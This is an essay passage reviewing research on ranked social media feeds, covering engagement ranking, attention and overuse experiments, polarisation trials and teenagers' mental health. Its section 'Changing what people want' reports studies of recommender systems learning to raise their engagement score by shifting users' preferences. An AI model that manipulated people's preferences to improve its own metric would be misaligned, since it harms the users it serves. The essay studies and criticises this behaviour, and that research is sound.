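Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From each user's roughly twenty tweets, they picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier. This feed drew on the same tweets, which suggests that ranking by engagement partly caused the hostility.

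But the simulated feed became calmer mainly by dropping many tweets from the other side. Twitter's own algorithm had shown users more of these than the chronological feed did, at 16% of political tweets compared with 11%. Ranking by stated preference also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People apparently dislike hostility mainly when it targets their own side. A partial remedy was to rank by stated preference first and break ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This satisfied users equally well, greatly reduced divisive content and did not reinforce echo chambers.

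Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the engagement algorithm had already selected half of them. A platform could choose from thousands, including polite posts by political opponents that users might be glad to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Americans in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, which may not lead to a lasting change in how people feel about their opponents. The findings apply most directly to the Twitter of early 2023, whose published weights favoured replies more strongly than X's do now.

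### When a pause reveals a weakness

Replying takes some effort, but a feed can also learn from actions people hardly notice, such as pausing. In the August code, X gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. Viewing time is more informative on apps that play one short video at a time, because every swipe shows how long someone watched.

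Suppose a fifteen-year-old who is unhappy with her body stops for twelve seconds on a video about a strict diet. She taps nothing, but the app records how long she stopped, though not why. The next day it shows her two similar videos, and she watches one to the end. Other people who paused on these videos also paused on before-and-after pictures of weight loss, so the app shows her those too. It has found a vulnerability that isn't in its records, as the chatbot did when it messaged lonely people after midnight.

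The process can also reinforce itself, because an app learns only about the videos it shows. If diet videos crowd out drawing tutorials, it has fewer chances to learn that she would have liked the tutorials more.

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal tested how TikTok learns a user's interests, using automated accounts that showed interest only by lingering on certain videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression. TikTok fairly objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. The experiment shows that lingering and rewatching are enough to steer a feed, but not how often they steer a real person's feed this far.

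An internal Meta study, which Reuters described in October 2025, examined what real teenagers saw on Instagram. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and its researchers then reviewed by hand a sample of what the teenagers had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts were what the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that prominently displayed or judged people's bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. A Meta spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products.

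The teenagers who felt worse therefore saw about three times as much of this content, but the study doesn't show why. Instagram's algorithm may have detected their pauses and shown them more. They may have searched for such posts or followed accounts that published them. The posts may also have caused the bad feelings. Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish the direction of cause and effect. Instagram could test this by reducing these posts for a random half of teenagers and later asking both halves the same question. The correlation still shows that this content was reaching the teenagers most likely to be hurt by it, and that Meta was able to find this out.

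### Changing what people want

A feed can learn what a user already responds to. If a company rewards the feed for engagement over weeks or months, the feed can also raise its score by changing what she responds to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man watches cooking videos for 20 minutes a day. If the app shows him celebrity feuds instead, he watches for 12 minutes a day at first, but after ten days he knows the characters and watches for 30. A system that maximises today's viewing will keep showing him cooking videos. Over thirty days, though, he would watch 600 minutes of cooking or 720 minutes of feuds, so a system trained on the monthly total will favour feuds. It can do this without any concept of a preference, just by finding that one sequence of videos leads to more viewing than another.

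*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used simulations to show that this incentive can appear by accident. The researchers began with learning systems meant to optimise only immediate results. When they added an outer layer of training, which compared several copies and kept those that performed best over time, the systems could learn to change their future circumstances in ways that improved their performance. In a simulated recommender, those circumstances included who the users were and what interested them. Companies arguably run a similar outer layer by hand when they use month-long A/B tests to choose between versions of a feed.

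Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before it reached real users. They then penalised the recommender for shifts that went well beyond a baseline, such as how preferences would have developed without its influence. In tests with simulated users, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement shifted preferences, and the penalty reduced the shifts while keeping engagement fairly high.

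The hardest part of this proposal is choosing the baseline. A music app that introduces someone to jazz changes his preferences, and he may be delighted. The calculation could give the same result for jazz as for celebrity feuds, so engagement data alone won't distinguish a change the user would welcome from one he would resent.

There is some evidence from outside simulation that feeds change what people choose. In a 2023 field experiment with 4,965 X users, described by Nature Asia, people assigned to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts. This doesn't show that X's system selected posts because they would change people's later behaviour. X's published formula scores the predicted response to one post at a time, so little in it would directly favour such posts. Other companies have trained for longer-term results. YouTube's engineers, for instance,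 reported in 2019 using reinforcement learning in a live recommender, but they did not report whether it changed what viewers wanted.

No published study seems to have shown a deployed feed learning to raise its score by shifting its users' preferences. Outsiders could easily miss this, since they rarely know what a company rewards its systems for or over what period. The company could check by randomly assigning some users to a feed trained on engagement over a day and others to one trained on engagement over a month. It could then compare how the two groups' interests changed and ask users whether they were glad of the change.

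## Have feeds damaged attention and self-control?

People who say that feeds have ruined attention may mean that people use feeds more than they want to, that feeds keep interrupting other activities, or that feeds have left people less able to concentrate even when their phones are off. The evidence is strong for overuse, decent for harm from interruptions, and much weaker for a loss of concentration. The main studies don't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of phones or social media in general.

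### Overuse

The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in *Digital Addiction* (2021), ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Their later summary, *Digital addiction: Evidence and policy implications* (2026), reports that at the start about 40% said they would ideally cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change. People don't have to act on such answers, so the experiment tested what they would do. An app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

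The economists wanted to separate two causes of overuse. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes a person use it more next month. The other is a self-control problem, where she plans to use it less tomorrow but doesn't.

To measure habit formation, researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If they had only been responding to the money, their use would have gone straight back up when the payments stopped.

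To measure self-control problems, the economists gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. People who always stick to their plans wouldn't need such a tool, yet 89% of those offered it used it. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

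Neither test directly measured how much app use comes from poor self-control, so the economists estimated it with a model of how people decide to use the apps, fitted to the results of both tests. In the model, people with no self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31%. That is about twice the reduction the limit tool achieved, so the figure depends heavily on the model. The tool plausibly addressed only part of the problem, because participants consistently underestimated their future use and so may have set their limits too high, and some could override a limit immediately.

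The effect also varied widely between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. The 31% estimate is therefore a poor guide to teenagers on TikTok today, who could be more or less affected.

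People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the value Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't show how much of the overuse the algorithm causes. Some people would probably overuse a chronological feed too. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A platform could apply this test by offering a random group of users the chance to turn off personalised ranking from the following week. If many accepted and were still glad a month later, the ranking was probably contributing to their overuse.

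### Staying because everyone else is there

A student with perfect self-control may still spend more time on TikTok than she would like, because all her friends are on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers then drew a random amount and offered it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss an offer she would have liked. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to deactivate together. Their 2026 summary, *Product market traps in social media*, gives these averages for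 current users:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student leaves and others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves and others are asked to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants on campus leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Together, these figures imply that the average TikTok user would be $24 worse off on a campus with TikTok than on one without it. If she were the only one to leave, she would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. Much of that $55 reflects the harm of being left out rather than the value of the app itself. Among users who stayed on Instagram despite wishing that they and their friends could all leave, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason, compared with 40% for TikTok. As a check, the researchers also asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% of students preferred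 a world without it.

It is less clear how many users are trapped, because the two measures disagree. Measured in money, 60% of TikTok users would gain if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would gain, but 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The results also cover only students and a four-week break.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses this research in a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues). He gives slightly different amounts, $59 and $28 for TikTok and $47 and $10 for Instagram, which apparently come from an earlier version of the paper. Sunstein points out that a product trap doesn't require addiction. He also reports his own survey, in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but would want $99 a month to give it up. Some people may regard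 their time on Facebook as wasted, but Sunstein acknowledges that others may have named a low price to protest being charged for something free.

A trap of this kind could arise on any platform that most of a student's friends use, even without the algorithm. The algorithm might make the trap worse by showing her more of what she would miss, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Interruptions

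Brief interruptions can disrupt demanding work. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes an experiment in which 2.8-second interruptions led people to make more errors on a task with a fixed sequence of steps. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory evidence that merely hearing a notification makes people do worse on tasks that need attention. It also cites field experiments in which people felt more attentive when they received fewer notifications or got them in batches. The evidence that a silent phone on the desk is distracting is more mixed, and meta-analyses find a small effect.

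These experiments are about phones in general, since a text from a parent can interrupt someone just as a feed can. A platform that tests which notifications bring people back has a reason to send more of those, but the experiments didn't measure how much this adds to the interruptions.

In the digital addiction experiment, people who cut their use reported better concentration and less distraction. This might be only because they picked up their phones less often, with no change in their ability to concentrate.

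### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo and colleagues tested concentration more directly. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. About half, chosen at random, started at once. The rest served as a control group for two weeks, then started their own block.

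The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute computer task in which people press a key when they see a city and hold back when they see a mountain. Nine out of ten pictures are cities, so it is easy to drift into pressing every time. The score reflects both missed cities and mistaken presses for mountains. The average score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 in the group that blocked the internet first. The waiting group went from 2.85 to 2.81, a negligible change, so practice at the task probably doesn't explain the first group's gain. When the waiting group later blocked the internet, its average score rose to 3.00.

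The first group's gain was small, roughly 0.2 standard deviations judging by the spread of scores. Castelo and colleagues compare the overall effect to reversing ten years of age-related decline, a figure that is large partly because this kind of attention declines slowly with age. The block improved mood and mental health more than it improved attention.

Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and only 119 kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis included people who broke the block, so the result doesn't come only from the most disciplined participants. But about a third of participants didn't complete all three surveys, and those who dropped out had worse attention at the start. Most of the sample also wanted to use their phones less, so the effect could be smaller for people who are content with how much they use theirs.

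Keeping the block on made surprisingly little difference. The effect size for the gain in attention was 0.26 for people who complied and 0.23 for everyone. Castelo and colleagues suggest that simply using the phone less may be enough. Alternatively, people may have tried harder on the second test because they expected to do better. They knew what the study was about, and the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention before it had blocked anything. Expectations could also have affected the computer task, though they are more likely to affect a questionnaire.

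If the gain is real, it suggests that constant internet access was reducing attention without permanently damaging it, since attention partly recovered within two weeks. The trial didn't isolate the effect of feeds, because the block also removed email, news and everything else online.

### Short videos and concentration

Short-video apps are a better place to look for an effect of the algorithm, because it chooses most of what people watch. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who were more engaged with short videos tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, which is the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). A correlation of −0.38 means that engagement statistically accounts for about 14% of the variation in attention. The results on cognition come from only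 14 of the studies.

Brown, a journalist at Reason magazine, writes in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* (2025) that all 14 studies were from China. She also points out that poorer cognition was only weakly linked to time spent watching (−0.20), more strongly to scores on addiction questionnaires (−0.37), and most strongly to emotional attachment to the apps (−0.55). Brown argues that if watching videos wore down attention, the amount of watching should matter more.

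Her argument has some force, but people are bad at reporting how long they spend on their phones, and such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and found that none had used records from phones or apps. Addiction questionnaires may make the correlation look stronger than it is. They ask whether people struggle to stop watching, so someone with poor impulse control is likely to score high whatever the videos have done to them.

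Even with perfect measurements, a correlation wouldn't show what causes what. Suppose that students who watch three hours of short videos a day do worse on an attention test than those who watch 20 minutes. The videos may have weakened their attention, or students who already find it hard to stick with a book may turn to videos more often. Students who sleep badly may both watch more at night and do worse on the test. Poor attention may also lead to compulsive watching, which then makes attention worse, as *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* proposes. About half of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed adjusted for other differences between people, most often age and gender, but this doesn't show whether watching affects attention, attention affects watching, or both.

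Experiments can settle whether the videos damage attention, but very few have been done. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lin and others that found the usual correlation in a survey but no significant change in sustained attention in a long-term experiment. That result is a reason to doubt that the whole correlation comes from videos damaging attention, though one experiment can't rule out a small effect or one that takes years. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of all 42 studies in their review as low or very low.

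None of this research isolates the algorithm's effect either, because it mostly compares heavy and light users of similar apps. An experiment could isolate it by giving half of its volunteers a personalised feed and the other half the same number of randomly chosen short videos, then testing everyone's attention a few months later.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Economists call a product addictive if using it builds a habit and people struggle to stick to their plans to use it less. The digital addiction experiment found both. Psychiatrists have a stricter standard. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, doesn't list social media addiction, though it does list gambling disorder, so an addiction doesn't have to involve a drug.

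Supporters of the term "addiction" rely on a comparison with gambling. Some people lose control of their social media use, feel something like withdrawal when they stop, and carry on even though it is harming them. Allcott and colleagues add that social media, like a gambling app, is available all day and that companies keep refining it through A/B tests. If a clinician would treat these symptoms as an addiction in a gambler, it seems arbitrary to call them a bad habit in an Instagram user.

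Opponents reply that the evidence of a true dependency is weak. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), summarises their argument that the research relies on self-reports, that other researchers haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users are not seriously impaired unless they already had other problems. Questionnaires can also make ordinary behaviour look like a symptom. In the digital addiction experiment, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate" addiction, but the signs included using a phone to relax before sleep. The economists' definition is broad too, since people also struggle to stick to their plans about diet and exercise.

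Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for the small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority. She argues that reserving the word for this group strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google over addictive design. Techdirt opposes that verdict, but Nesi's distinction doesn't depend on Techdirt's view of the law.

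Her position fits the evidence best. Many people lose some time to poor self-control, and a minority lose a great deal. Even the 13% who lost more than 100 minutes a day may not be addicted in the clinical sense, because that figure doesn't measure how badly overuse impaired their lives.

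## Have feeds made politics more hostile?

A feed that uses up an hour of someone's evening mainly harms that person, but if it also makes her dislike people who vote differently, it affects people who never open the app. Researchers usually measure this dislike as *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 points.

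Several experiments changed people's feeds drastically without any detectable effect on hostility. Others, most of which targeted hostile posts directly, changed it by about two points. These results are compatible and suggest that what a feed shows has a small effect on how its users feel about their political opponents. It is harder to tell whether feeds have made politics nastier by changing what politicians and other popular accounts post.

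### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta worked with academics on three experiments that each changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could not censor the findings, according to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023).

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave people a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram instead of the algorithmic one. They spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. People also saw more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which Meta's algorithm normally pushes down. The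 chronological feed did not detectably change affective polarisation or how far apart people were on the issues.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports another experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. They saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but polarisation again stayed the same.

The third experiment tested the popular idea that feeds polarise people by trapping them in echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the typical American user got about half of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. The researchers then reduced the share of content from these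 sources from 54% to 36% for a random group among 23,377 users. Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggested several reasons for these null results. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people also get political information elsewhere.

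Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. This is a serious objection to the experiment's findings on misinformation. It is a weaker objection to the result on hostility, because people with chronological feeds saw far less hateful content than the control group and still felt no warmer towards the other side.

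### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers took it away. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both adding and removing an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the 4,965 Americans in the study had been using the chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

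Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were used to it. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

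Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts over liberal ones and showed far fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later switched to the chronological feed, which contains everyone they follow. The researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not.

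This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers had data on which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed. They also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would have tested the explanation directly. People who had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, may simply react differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

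If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the Meta experiments may have missed some effects because the algorithm had already shaped who people followed. That could explain why opinions on policy didn't change in 2020, but not why hostility didn't change, because switching on X's algorithm didn't make people more hostile either.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only how prominently X displayed hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 American users before the 2024 presidential election and gave them a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, without X's permission.

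*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About 11% of the posts people saw before the intervention met that threshold. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for a week.

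Users whose extension moved hostile posts down saw 91% fewer of them than their control group, and afterwards rated the other party 2.1 points warmer. Those whose extension added hostile posts saw 23% more of them and rated the other party 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. This imprecision may also explain why a modest increase in hostile posts appeared to matter as much as removing nearly all of them.

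Nearly three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more hostile posts reported more, but these differences had gone by the final survey. The researchers measured warmth towards the other party only once after the experiment, the next day, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted. They also excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% politics, for whom moving hostile posts would presumably have done little.

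Moving these posts had no detectable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. That is encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to make this change, but the study was too small to detect a minor loss of engagement.

Feeds can also change how hostile people believe others are. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets people install their own feed algorithms. Users with an engagement-based feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other side. The researchers also built a feed that reduced the influence of the accounts such algorithms usually amplify, without filtering posts by content. Its users saw fewer toxic posts and enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

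### Six months of alternative feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on more platforms. They held a competition for feed algorithms that might improve political life, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their browser extension then changed what 9,386 American users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from around the 2024 election until early 2025.

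Several of the algorithms used some form of *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In one version, a language model estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. The post's bridging score was the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a joke about a Republican senator gets 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, while a post about waiting times at veterans' hospitals gets 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so a feed that ranked by average appeal would treat them equally. Their bridging scores are 2 and 3, and the algorithm required at least 3, so only the second post would be eligible.

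| Alternative feed | What it did | Fall in polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as liberals taking conservative positions | Not significant |
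| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | 0.044 SD |

Across all five feeds, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 points. People felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. They also trusted people in general slightly more. The feeds had no detectable effect on support for political violence or on empathy for the other side.

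The polarisation result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the feeds had done nothing and the ten tests were independent, at least one would still have passed about 40% of the time. But most of the feeds aimed to change polarisation, and all five estimates were in the same direction. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues also makes a chance result less likely. Another weakness is that only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out had made the groups differ.

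Diverse Approval, the feed that relied most directly on approval from both parties, did not clearly reduce polarisation. The experiment therefore supports careful changes to ranking in general better than it supports this form of bridging. But it doesn't show that Diverse Approval was worse than the other feeds, since the differences between such small effects could easily be due to chance.

The new feeds had little effect on how long people spent on the platforms. On average, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own algorithm wasn't as good as possible at holding attention. Users, mainly those with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds, reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and posts that contradict people's preconceptions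 can be unpleasant to read, and that these feeds may have pushed out posts people valued.

### Why the results are compatible

The experiments changed very different amounts of hostile content. In 2020, only about 7 of every 100 posts a typical Facebook user saw were political, and roughly 4 of those came from like-minded sources. If the cut made by Nyhan and colleagues fell evenly on all topics, it removed one or two of these political posts, along with many non-political ones. The extension on X pushed nearly 10 hostile posts out of sight for every 100 posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi similarly notes that changing which side's posts people see often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

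Switching between X's two feeds also changes the amount of hostility much less than the extension did. The Milli audit found that political tweets in the chronological feed were often hostile too. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut hateful content sharply, but it also showed people more political content, and the two changes may have offset each other.

The null results also don't rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out a change of 0.12 SD or more, but that is over four times the effect that Stray and colleagues found with their alternative feeds, so an effect as small as theirs could have gone undetected in the 2020 experiment.

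The effect of a feed may also depend on how settled a person's political feelings already are. Someone who has used Facebook for twelve years and watches cable news every evening has firm feelings about the other party by October of an election year, and three months of different posts may not shift them. The same feed might have a much larger effect on a seventeen-year-old who is just starting to follow politics, but none of these experiments tested this.

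### What happens when everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose a politician has 500,000 followers, and her angry posts reach twice as many of them as her measured ones. She won't notice if researchers push her angry posts down for 50 of those followers, but if the platform does it for everyone, she has a reason to write differently, and so do her rivals and the journalists who cover them. An experiment on individuals can't detect this effect, because the treatment and control groups read posts by the same politicians.

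Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to such incentives. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents, which described a Polish party that had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The party blamed Facebook's 2018 change to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. A party has a motive to blame someone else for its own negative campaigning, but the explanation fits what the change rewarded.

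Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts them, for this reason and because less polarised users would share fewer polarising posts. They also couldn't change feeds in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling. These are good reasons to think that a permanent change could have a larger effect than 1.5 points, but there is no good estimate of how much larger. To get one, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole regions or language communities, then measure what people posted and how they felt.

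Some features of the experiments could have inflated the effects instead. Piccardi and colleagues studied people with political feeds in the months before a presidential election, when hostile posts were plentiful. Most people on most platforms see much less politics, so reducing the hostile posts in their feeds would probably have a smaller effect.

### Feeds and the long rise in polarisation

Stray and colleagues report that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, or about 24 points in total. Their alternative feeds reduced it by as much as it rises in two and a half years. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect they found to about three years of change.

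These comparisons are accurate but can make the effects sound larger than they are. A fall of 1.5 points is about 6% of the total rise. There is also no sign that the effects accumulate. Six months of alternative feeds produced no larger change than one week without hostile posts, although this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different measures. A platform that used a better algorithm for ten years might reduce polarisation by 1.5 points in total, rather than 1.5 points every six months.

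The timing also points to other causes. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and if polarisation rose steadily, more than half of the increase came before then. Political scientists have several explanations that don't involve feeds. Since the 1970s, Americans have increasingly sorted themselves into parties by ideology, religion and race, so members of opposing parties are more likely to differ in other ways too. The parties in Congress have moved apart, and talk radio and cable news built large partisan audiences before feeds existed.

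Comparisons between groups and countries support this case. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used data up to 2016 and found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who were then the least likely to use social media. In a separate study of twelve rich countries, they found that polarisation had fallen over four decades in half of them, although people in all twelve had taken up the internet. If feeds were the main cause, the trends would probably be more similar across countries.

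This evidence is a strong argument against feeds as the main cause of political hostility, but a weaker one against feeds as a contributor. The older causes might have stopped increasing hostility by 2010, with feeds continuing the trend. Older Americans may also have absorbed online hostility indirectly, from television programmes that reported on it and politicians who had learned to write for a hostile online audience. The experiments can't rule out either possibility, but they make it unlikely that a typical user's dislike of the other party comes mostly from the posts her feed showed her, because removing nearly all the hostile ones made so little difference.

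## Have feeds harmed adolescents' mental health?

The experiments on political hostility studied adults, but much of the public worry about feeds concerns teenagers. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate the question of whether social media is safe for the teenagers who use it today from the question of whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm in many Western countries. The answers could differ, just as a drug could injure thousands of patients a year without explaining a rise in the national death rate.

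Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and Zach Rausch openly present their chapter as the case against social media. They conclude that social media is not safe and that it contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent mental health problems. Their evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

### What teenagers and companies report

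Haidt and Rausch set out seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them and from inside the companies. The other four are correlations at one point in time, studies that follow people over time, experiments in which people cut back their use, and natural experiments, which compare places that got the technology at different times.

The testimony is most convincing about harms that a teenager can identify directly. For example, we don't need a controlled trial to know that blackmail distresses teenagers. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. In 2022, Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion (blackmail using sexual images), and an employee thought these were a small fraction of the cases.

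The total number harmed is less certain. Haidt and Rausch think that more than ten million American adolescents a year suffer some harm from social media. To estimate sexual harassment, they apply the 13% figure to all 39 million users aged 10 to 19, although it comes from 13- to 15-year-olds on one app. They also miscalculate the result as 5.7 million, when 13% of 39 million is about 5.1 million. But even a tenth of their overall total would still be a million young people a year.

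Testimony is weaker evidence about depression. In a Pew Research Center survey, 25% of American teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health, while 10% of all teenagers said it helped. Haidt and Rausch compare such reports to people identifying a food allergy, which they can do because the reaction is quick and happens repeatedly. That seems right for lost sleep, which half of the girls reported. It is less convincing for a depression that develops over a year, especially when teenagers, parents and teachers keep hearing that phones cause depression.

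### Small correlations

In a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour, and 2.65 times as likely among girls. By contrast, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing across three large datasets.

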